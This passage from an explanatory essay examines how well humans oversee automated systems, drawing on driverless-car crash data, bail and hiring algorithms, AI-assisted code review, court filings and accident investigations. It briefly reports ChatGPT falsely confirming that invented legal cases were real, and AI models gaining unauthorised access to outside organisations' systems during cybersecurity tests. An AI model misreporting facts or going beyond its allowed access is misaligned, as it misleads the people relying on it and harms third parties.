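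Most of the drivers in those 59 crashes were presumably looking elsewhere, but an experiment at Volvo Cars suggests that looking at the road is not enough to prevent a crash. In the study, published in 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a semi-autonomous car on a test track. The car drove reliably until it approached a stationary car or a large bag and did not react. Twenty-one people let it hit the object, a share that The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* reports as almost 30%.

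The researchers had told participants about the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The 21 who crashed were all looking at the object they hit. They apparently expected the car to deal with it and realised too late that it would not. An operator who opens the right display without taking in the reading makes a similar error. A camera that checks where the driver is looking would not have detected a problem.

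Nearly three-quarters of the participants avoided the object, a higher correction rate than most reviewers achieved in the experiments on AI advice. But it may not be high enough for driving. If a car failed to react to a hazard once every 100,000 miles, and its supervisor missed 28% of these failures, it would crash 2.8 times per million miles. US police reports record about 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles of ordinary driving, so this one kind of failure would cause nearly as many crashes as ordinary driving does from all causes. The failure rate is invented, and a more reliable car would fail less often, but its supervisor would also have even less reason to expect a failure.

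### Nobody in the car drives

Waymo publishes the most detailed record of driving without a person at the wheel. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares their crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance. It includes crashes that other people caused.

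| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,023 | about 182 | 82% | 79–85% |
| *Injury crashes by type:* | | | | |
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
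| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–100% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

The intervals assume that Waymo's crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, and that the human benchmark is exact. They therefore account for chance variation in Waymo's crash count but not for a badly chosen benchmark, which is the more serious worry.

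Crash reports for driverless cars and human drivers are not directly comparable. US rules long required driverless-car companies to report any contact. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph, and few human drivers would call the police about that. Waymo therefore compares injuries and airbag deployments. It also raises the human injury figure, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. With this correction, Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers; without it, the reduction would be about 74%. Airbag deployments, for which Waymo makes no correction, are also 82% lower.

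The choice of benchmark also matters a great deal within each city. Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the districts where its cars drive most, which is reasonable because busy districts are more dangerous. Its injury-crash rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reported reductions of 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles therefore differ more because of the human figures than because of how the cars performed.

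Waymo's staff wrote the studies behind this method, but the studies passed peer review and the data are public. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles. At 56.7 million miles, they found that collisions between vehicles at intersections had fallen the most. In the newest data, single-vehicle crashes have fallen slightly more than those collisions.

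The best independent check is a preprint from the insurers' institute, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read accounts of 736 crashes from several companies and judged that only 22% were crashes a reasonable person might have reported to the police. These included 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Allowing for chance in a count of 64, the reduction could be roughly 59% to 75%. These judgments are subjective, but the researchers would have had to count about 200 Waymo crashes instead of 64 to erase the difference.

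IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an 81% lower rate of injury crashes for Waymo than for human drivers, almost the same reduction as Waymo's own figure. IIHS's and Waymo's results agree less well for individual cities. When crashes without injuries are included, IIHS's rate for Waymo was 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Part of the gap between the two San Francisco results may arise because Teoh and colleagues used human crashes from the whole urban area, whereas Waymo gave more weight to those in the districts it serves. The evidence that Waymo reduces injury crashes is much stronger than the evidence for the exact reduction in any one city.

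Waymo's cars are also newer than most and carry expensive sensors. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that comparing them with an average of human-driven cars that includes old ones mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Researchers at the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested this using liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for the newest ones, which have modern driver assistance. The crash types are further evidence against the critics' explanation, because emergency braking mainly prevents a car from hitting the one ahead, while Waymo's largest reductions are at intersections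 and in single-vehicle crashes.

The benchmark includes people who drive drunk, exhausted or while looking at a phone. This is the right comparison for the effect on public safety, since such people do drive, but a sober, attentive driver can't use it to work out how much safer she would be in a robotaxi. Waymo would like to compare its cars with unimpaired drivers but says that nobody records how many miles those drivers cover.

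The results also do not extend to all driving. They exclude freeways, and the cities have little snow. The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars use only roads that the company mapped in advance.

*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) also reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. An empty car has no occupants to injure, but its airbags can still deploy, so empty miles cannot explain the whole reduction. They matter more if the aim is to transport people. If half the miles are empty, 82% fewer crashes per mile than private drivers, who are always in their own cars, becomes 64% fewer per mile with a passenger. Human taxi drivers also cover many miles without a fare, so Waymo would compare more favourably with them.

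No one can yet draw a firm conclusion about deaths. At the US average of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be involved in three or four deaths over 271 million miles. With so few expected, one death or six could occur even if there were no difference from human driving. The average also includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor guide to city streets. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it has driven too few miles.

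Crash rates differ between driverless car companies, so one company's record cannot be used to predict another's. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the human drivers, but Cruise, which was owned by General Motors, had a significantly higher one. Cruise has since closed its robotaxi service. Other companies do not publish enough mileage data to calculate their crash rates.

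Many of the remaining crashes involve errors by people outside the car, whom automating it doesn't replace. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo only 40% less often.

### The people behind a driverless car

Engineers write and update a driverless car's software, mapping staff maintain its street maps, and technicians repair the car and maintain its sensors. When the software cannot interpret a situation, it can request information from a remote worker. Waymo's crash rates therefore measure how the car performs with this human support, and nobody has published a rate for the car without it.

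In January 2024, a Waymo in San Francisco entered an intersection on a red light after a remote worker gave it a wrong instruction. A moped rider braked, fell and slid, without touching the Waymo. This was a commission error, in which the machine acted on a person's wrong advice. Waymo's safety comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its car, because police data on human drivers leave them out too. An error like this can therefore cause a fall without affecting the published crash rate.

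In May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a telephone pole in a Phoenix alley. The software underestimated the damage the pole could do, and the map did not mark a hard edge between the roadway and the poles. Waymo recalled 672 vehicles and changed the software and the maps. Unlike a driver's mistake, which usually affects one car, a mistake in shared software is present in every car that runs it. But the company can also correct it in all of them at once, which no one can do for human drivers.

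Remote help can also run short when too many cars need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and Waymo's cars sent a surge of precautionary requests for people to confirm what to do. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they blocked streets, and the company suspended its service.

In the most damaging case, in October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The software misjudged the type of collision and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. An attentive driver would probably have stayed put. Teoh and colleagues identify this crash and a supervised Uber test car's fatal collision with a pedestrian in 2018 as the two that were enough to shut down driverless programmes.

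### Does human error cause 94% of crashes?

Advocates of automated cars have often claimed that human error causes 94% of crashes, implying that automation could prevent nearly all of them. The number comes from a US government survey of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. Investigators went to the scene and recorded one "critical reason" for each crash, usually the last failure before it. They assigned that reason to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the road or weather in 2%, and the reason was unknown in the rest.

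In its 2015 summary of the survey, NHTSA warned readers not to interpret the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. For example, a driver might crash after reaching a junction too fast at dusk, with worn brakes and a stop sign hidden by branches. The survey's rule allows only one reason, and the driver's late reaction came last, so the survey would record a driver error, although trimming the branches might also have prevented the crash. Because drivers are nearly always the last to act, a rule like this will attribute most crashes to them whatever else went wrong.

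Even if drivers could have prevented every crash in the 94%, automated cars would not necessarily do so. In 2020, Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at the insurers' institute reanalysed the survey's crashes by type of error. They estimated that only about a third resulted from failing to perceive a hazard or from incapacity, such as drunkenness or falling asleep. Better sensors and a computer that cannot get drunk or fall asleep should prevent these. Most of the others involved choices, such as driving too fast, or misjudgements of what another driver would do. An automated car would prevent those only if its designers made it drive cautiously and predict other people's actions well.

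Waymo designs its cars to keep to the speed limit, which may be one reason its reduction in injury crashes is much larger than a third. But the 82% figure was measured for particular cars on particular streets, and it does not depend on the 94% figure. Automated cars can also have crashes that a person would not, such as the one with the telephone pole, and a survey of human crashes cannot predict how many.

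Like other accident figures, the survey also leaves out the crashes that people avoided. At 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, a US driver travels about 300,000 miles between police-reported crashes. Over that distance, the driver brakes for children, yields to someone running a red light and steers around fallen ladders. An automated car has to do all of this at least as well before it reduces crashes overall.

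## Records from courts, hiring, software and office work

Judges and hiring managers now often receive a machine's recommendation that they may overrule. Their mistakes are harder to detect than mistakes on the road, which can show up as crashes, because nobody finds out how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released or how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Researchers have to estimate these outcomes to tell whether people overrule the recommendations wisely.

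### Bail judges who overrule a risk score

Soon after an arrest in the US, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial. In many courts, an algorithm first scores the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommends release or detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overruled the algorithm in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

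Court records show what released defendants did, but not what detained defendants would have done if released. The estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm therefore ranges from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that all or none of the detained defendants would have misbehaved.

Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by using the court's roughly random assignment of judges to cases. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 20% of those she releases commit misconduct. The algorithm could also release 80, the ones with the lowest scores, including some people she jailed. Other judges saw similar defendants, and some released nearly everyone with scores that low, so the researchers could use their records to work out how the algorithm's 80 would have behaved. If 17% of that group would commit misconduct, the judge's choices raised the rate by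 three percentage points. Where no judge released everyone with scores that low, the researchers compared stricter and more lenient judges and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. Because the judge and the algorithm release the same number of people, the method does not count leniency as an error.

In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues had similarly used random assignment to study New York City judges who had no algorithm. They started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was on record. They let an algorithm choose which of these defendants to jail until it jailed as many as the stricter judges did. In one simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. That study compared an algorithm with judges working alone, whereas Angelova and colleagues compared an algorithm with people who see its advice and may reject it.

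Angelova and colleagues found that the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. The journal version of the paper gives the same 90% and 10%. Beating the algorithm is half of the test for synergy, but the study did not observe these judges working without the algorithm, so it can't show whether they did better with it than they would have alone.

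The stronger judges resembled the weaker ones in age, politics and experience, though far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They also overruled the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. A model trained to imitate the weaker judges made better decisions than they did, as with the admissions committee that Robyn Dawes studied. The stronger judges did better than the model trained to imitate them, so they probably knew something useful that was not in its data. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after a case in which another defendant had committed a violent offence while on release.

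The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably, so courts could not use them to decide which judges may overrule the algorithm. The setting may also have put human judgement at a disadvantage. Judges in this city usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes, so they had little information beyond what the algorithm used.

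People can catch more of a system's errors when they have better information of their own. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied child-welfare hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decided which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had made the county's software show some wrong risk scores. Staff did not know about the fault, yet they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They had details from the call and the family's records, so a wrong score did not necessarily mislead them.

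### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Employers face the same problem, because they never learn how rejected applicants would have performed. A 2018 study by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li examined 15 companies that introduced a computerised test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire a yellow applicant even when a green one was available. After the companies introduced the test, new hires stayed in the job about 15% longer.

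The researchers then compared managers who had similar applicants. The more often managers overruled the test, the sooner their hires tended to leave. If managers had overruled it because they were good at spotting talent, their hires should have stayed longer. Some green applicants whom managers had passed over were hired later, so the researchers could observe some of the missing outcomes. These workers tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants chosen ahead of them.

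The hiring study therefore found augmentation, but it also suggests that the companies would have gained more if managers had overruled the test less often. Unlike the bail study, it did not estimate what share of managers made good overrides, so a few managers may have been right to trust their own judgement even though overrides led to worse results on average.

### Aims that the score leaves out

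These judges and managers may have had other goals, so a decision that looks like an error by the algorithm's standard could be right by theirs. A manager may prefer a productive worker who leaves after a year to a mediocre one who stays for three. A judge may release a defendant with a higher risk score because the defendant would lose his job if jailed, or may worry much more about violence than about missed court dates.

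Angelova and colleagues tested part of this reply. The law in their city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which gives the comparison a clear standard. They repeated the analysis counting only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent offences, and again with each type of misconduct weighted by its cost to society. They also looked separately at defendants of different races, ages and education levels. The results were similar each time, so a special concern with violence, for example, does not explain the judges' poor performance. Such checks cannot detect every private motive, and they would work less well for sentencing, where the law lets judges pursue several aims and an algorithm may measure only one.

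Some of the aims that a score leaves out concern the judge more than the defendant. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They soon returned to their usual practice, and misconduct rates changed little. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. These results are consistent with recommendations reducing the blame judges expect for mistakes, since a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice can point to that advice if the defendant commits a crime.

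People may therefore follow a machine they do not believe. This complicates the laboratory evidence on automation bias, because participants in those studies usually had no career to protect. A judge who follows an algorithm to avoid blame will not become more independent after a course on its limits.

### Twice as much code to review

Software companies record much more of the checking itself. A developer who wants to change shared code submits a *pull request*, which a colleague usually reviews before the change is merged into the product. If the change later causes trouble, somebody can undo, or *revert*, it.

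*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer, per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
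| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Pull requests per developer rose to 2.09 times their earlier level. Some of that increase had causes other than AI, and He and colleagues' main estimate of the gain associated with AI is about 1.5 times. The company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because more developers were active, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

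A silent approval doesn't prove carelessness, since a reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to add. The records also don't suggest that reviewers were especially lenient towards AI. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled AI-authored were as likely as others to get a human review. The AI-labelled pull requests also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. The main problem seems to have been the number of pull requests. Part of the decline in human review was also deliberate, because late in the period the company began letting AI review and automatic approval replace it for some changes.

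Two studies of open-source projects found very different review rates for code written with AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so it may reflect which developers use AI most. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without any explicit review. Those from people with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. When people wrote code without AI, those with little ownership waited longer than core members. Both studies can identify AI use only where it leaves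 a trace, and they cover different projects, which may explain the difference in their review rates.

### What a flat revert rate can tell us

At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly after the share of changes that reviewers commented on halved. If human review had been catching many serious defects, we might expect reverts to have increased. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same part of the code. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, since staff would probably notice and undo changes that quickly broke the product.

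An unchanged revert rate is much weaker evidence that review still works. A defect leads to a revert only if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular change and undoes that change instead of writing a fix. Suppose human review catches 40% of defects at first and 20% later. The invented figures below show two ways the revert rate could stay the same.

| Per 1,000 changes | Before | Later, with cleaner code | Later, with defects noticed less often |
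|---|---|---|---|
| Defects written | 50 | 38 | 50 |
| Caught in review | 20 | 8 | 10 |
| Merged into the product | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Reverted | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Not reverted | 20 | 20 | 30 |

In the middle column, better code makes up for weaker review. In the last column, a third more defects reach the product, but staff trace and undo a smaller share of them, which could easily happen when fewer people have read the code. A manager who saw only the reverts could not tell these two cases apart. A third possible explanation is that the AI reviewers caught some of what people missed.

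A flat revert rate can also hide a growing number of reverts. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times the earlier number, but pull requests per developer rose faster. Pull requests to fix bugs rose to 2.6 times the earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes dealt with old defects or with new ones in AI-written code, which one would need to know to judge the quality of review. Their measures also miss undiscovered security holes and code that will be hard to change in two years. Review also teaches colleagues how the code works, and revert counts don't measure how much of that learning is lost.

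Planting known defects in a sample of changes, as Mitchell and colleagues suggested for AI agents, would show how many of them reviewers miss.

### Invented cases in court filings

Documents are harder to study than code because few workplaces record who checked what. Court filings are a partial exception, since the opposing side has a reason to look for mistakes. In the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers gave a New York federal court a brief citing fake cases generated by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and got the reply that they were. In 2023, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Asking the same program again provided almost no independent check, whereas searching a legal database would have exposed the fake cases within minutes.

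Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public list of court cases worldwide in which a decision finds or implies that someone relied on AI-fabricated material, most often a citation. The list passed 500 cases in late 2025 and has grown since. Many of the filings came from people representing themselves rather than from lawyers.

The count of court filings that cite invented cases shows that people do file AI output without checking it, but not how often, because nobody knows how many filings are prepared with AI. If 1,000 such filings came from 100,000 prepared with AI, the rate would be one in 100, but if they came from 10 million, it would be one in 10,000. The count is also too low, because a filing is listed only if somebody looks up the citation and the court then writes about it. A rising total could mean that lawyers have become more careless, that more of them use AI, or that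 judges have become better at spotting invented cases.

In each case on the list, the person who filed the document did not verify the citation, but an opposing lawyer, a clerk or a judge caught the error. The list leaves out invented citations that careful authors removed before filing, although those are the best evidence that checking works.

### Do people say they check?

Surveys can capture checking that leaves no record. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the US in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (September 2026). About 70% thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers to an open question about whether they checked its output, 75% said they did so at least sometimes.

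The 75% includes people with different habits. Only 13% said they always check, while 28% answered yes without elaborating. About a quarter described comparing the output with another source, such as a search engine or a website. Reasons for checking included having seen AI make mistakes, fear of embarrassment and an employer's rules. People who did not check often said the task was unimportant or they had come to trust the AI. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Some had checked at first but later stopped, as the research on complacency would predict.

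About 11% said they check when an answer looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. This saves time but misses errors that look plausible, such as an invented court case with a realistic name and date. Kelley and colleagues warn that these users may miss mistakes that are hard to spot.

The true rate of checking is probably lower than the rate reported in the survey. Respondents had just answered questions about how often AI makes mistakes and what kinds it makes, which may have led them to describe themselves as careful. People also tend to remember the times they checked and forget the times they didn't. A developer who approves a pull request after a quick glance could truthfully report that he reviews AI code, so even an honest "yes" doesn't show whether the check found anything. Several of the researchers work at Google, which sells AI products. The answers also predate more than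 a year of changes in those products.

### Who made each error, and who caught it

Unlike these records, the logs of three X-ray experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory identify both the person or machine that made an error and the one that found it. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-Ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how one scientist worked with a team of AI agents to map samples made of tiny crystals. A lead agent took instructions and passed work to four specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and produced live plots. The experiments took more than 50 hours, and the system kept every message.

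A language model then went through the messages and identified 392 corrections. The table adds up the results of the three experiments.

| Error introduced by | Errors | Caught by the scientist | Caught by the lead agent | Caught by specialist agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 | 2 | 14 | 5 |
| Lead agent | 190 | 27 | 88 | 75 |
| Specialist agents | 145 | 26 | 66 | 53 |
| Unclear | 36 | 2 | 8 | 26 |
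| All | 392 | 57 | 176 | 159 |

The agents caught 19 of the scientist's 21 errors. Most of these were slips, misread information or poor estimates, such as naming the wrong data folder or giving a value off by a factor of ten. The scientist caught 53 of the agents' errors, about one in six of those whose source was clear. The agents caught the rest, and the lead agent found nearly half of its own errors.

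The scientist had fewer recorded errors but wrote less than 1% of the text, and so had far fewer chances to make one. The counts therefore don't show who was more accurate. The table also leaves out errors that nobody noticed, so one in six is not a correction rate. Over a third of the corrections dealt only with a mistaken statement and required no change to the work. Two models from another company checked the chain of messages behind each correction and confirmed 84% and 79% of them, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than any single entry.

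Who caught the errors also depended on the set-up. In the second experiment, the lead agent could keep less of the conversation in its working memory, and the specialists corrected many of its statements about their programs. The specialists caught half of all the errors in that experiment. The scientist caught 9%, compared with 18% in the third experiment.

The scientist often caught different kinds of errors than the agents did. Agents tended to find problems in code and logs, while the scientist looked at the plots and asked whether the results made physical sense. In one case, the scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed that the setting was correct. The scientist then noticed on a plot that the measurements still fell on a grid 0.05 mm apart, because the program was not applying the setting. Checking the settings again would not have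 revealed the error.

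## Accident investigations and responsibility for the outcome

While the Brookhaven logs list errors that somebody caught, accident investigators trace how an error got past several people and machines without being caught in time. Their reports cannot show how often this happens, but many of them identify decisions that people made months or years before the accident.

### A cruise ship 17 miles off course

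On 9 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. About 52 minutes later, the antenna cable of its GPS receiver came loose, according to *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's speed and heading and ignores wind and current. It chirped for one second and showed two small abbreviations, SOL and DR, on a screen in the chart room, away from where the officers usually stood. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates as if they were satellite positions, while wind and sea slowly pushed the ship off course. The next evening the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 nautical miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody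 was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue cost about $7 million.

The crew had several ways to find the error during the voyage.

| Check | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Plotting the position on a chart every hour | The officers copied the position from the same GPS receiver |
| Alarm for a doubtful position | It compared the receiver's estimate with the autopilot's, and both used the same speed and heading |
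| Alarm for shallow water | The crew had left it at 0 metres, the harbour setting, instead of 3 |
| Loran-C, a separate radio navigation receiver | It worked, but nobody compared it properly with the GPS |
| Buoys marking the route | One officer mistook another buoy for the first; the next officer never saw the second |
| Lookouts | They reported unexpected lights and discoloured water, but the officer did nothing |

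The hourly plot and the position alarm could not have revealed the error, because they used the same information as the display they were meant to check. Plotting kept the officers busy but did not help them find out whether the position was right, much as Bainbridge had warned about operators who log readings.

The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers twice that afternoon and found them about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the ship's position, which was many miles off course by then, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking. The second officer told the master that he had seen a buoy when he had not. He explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

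Fishermen noticed the ship in an area where large cruise ships rarely went, and one boat radioed a cruise ship at that position more than an hour and a half before the grounding. But the call conveyed no urgency and came amid conversation in Portuguese, so the NTSB thought it reasonable that the second officer had not responded.

The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs, the cruise line's training, and the design of the bridge system. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had programmed it to mark its data as invalid when it lost the satellite signal. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to check for that mark, because its designers expected a GPS receiver to send only satellite positions. The installer had not connected a loud external alarm, and the cruise line had bought none of the autopilot manufacturer's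 training. The NTSB thought that a failure mode and effects analysis, the scoring method described earlier for medical AI, would probably have revealed the system's weaknesses.

### Air France 447 and the sudden handover

The pilots of Air France flight 447 had less than four and a half minutes to notice a failure, compared with more than a day for the ship's officers. On 1 June 2009, their Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes before the failure, with two copilots in charge.

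*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigators, the BEA, concludes that ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections. One copilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The crew never diagnosed the stall, and everyone on board died when the aircraft hit the sea.

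A pilot normally recovers from a stall by lowering the nose. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, but the pilots never mentioned it. The warning's design was also confusing. At very low measured speeds, the computers rejected the readings that triggered the warning, so it could stop while the aircraft was still stalled and start again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

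The blocked tubes made the speed readings unreliable only temporarily, but the pilots kept making errors until the crash. This fits Bainbridge's prediction that operators would have to take over with little warning and use skills they had seldom practised. The copilots had no high-altitude training in flying the aircraft by hand or in the procedure for unreliable speed readings.

AVweb reports that Airbus and Air France already knew the tubes were deficient and that modifications to the aircraft had begun two days before the crash. The European regulator had examined earlier icing events and decided not to require replacement. But crews on similar aircraft had lost their speed readings before and kept control, so the handover did not make a crash inevitable.

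### The supervising driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with an operator in the driver's seat. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the car hit her but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. According to Fortune (2019), investigators found that Uber's design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

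By the time the software determined that a collision was imminent, avoiding it would have required harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. Uber had also barred the software from emergency braking that would only reduce the severity of a crash, and relied on the operator to step in. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about one second before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

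The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which the cockpit experiments had shown 25 years earlier. It also listed contributing causes, including Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency.

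Uber had also switched off the Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while Uber's software was driving, without fully replacing them. It relied on the operator to step in when the software failed, but the software handled most of the route successfully, which gave her less reason to keep watching. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available again during automated driving. It also told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

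These changes reduced the dependence on the operator. Telling her to concentrate harder would not have done so, and the Volvo test-track experiment showed that even drivers whose eyes are on the road can fail to respond.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft had MCAS, a feature that could push the nose down when a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and in both accidents that sensor's reading was wrong. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots eventually lost control.

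Pilots could stop MCAS by following an existing procedure to switch off the motor that adjusts the tail. Boeing assumed they would do so when it assessed how dangerous a fault would be. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing's simulator tests of pilots' responses reproduced the nose-down movement but not the sensor failure behind it. In a real failure, the sensor's wrong reading also shook the control column and set off warnings about speed and altitude. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NTSB cites competing pilot warnings and flawed safety assumptions on Boeing 737* (2019) describes alarms that "shook, clacked and lit up throughout the cockpit".

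The pilots in the accidents did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB criticised the method behind that assumption rather than the pilots. It found that guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, let manufacturers assume how pilots would respond without clearly telling them to consider several simultaneous alerts. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew had probably never heard of the feature they were dealing with.

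Boeing had assumed that crews would correct a high share of faults, but had not measured this under realistic conditions. A small error in that assumption has a large effect on the expected number of crashes. If crews recover from 90% of faults rather than 99%, one fault in 10 ends in a crash instead of one in 100, so there are ten times as many crashes with the same equipment.

Reason called such weaknesses latent conditions because they can go unnoticed in a system until something triggers them. For example, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations' systems during tests. It traced the incidents to a "configuration error" that gave the models internet access.

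### The failures that crews caught

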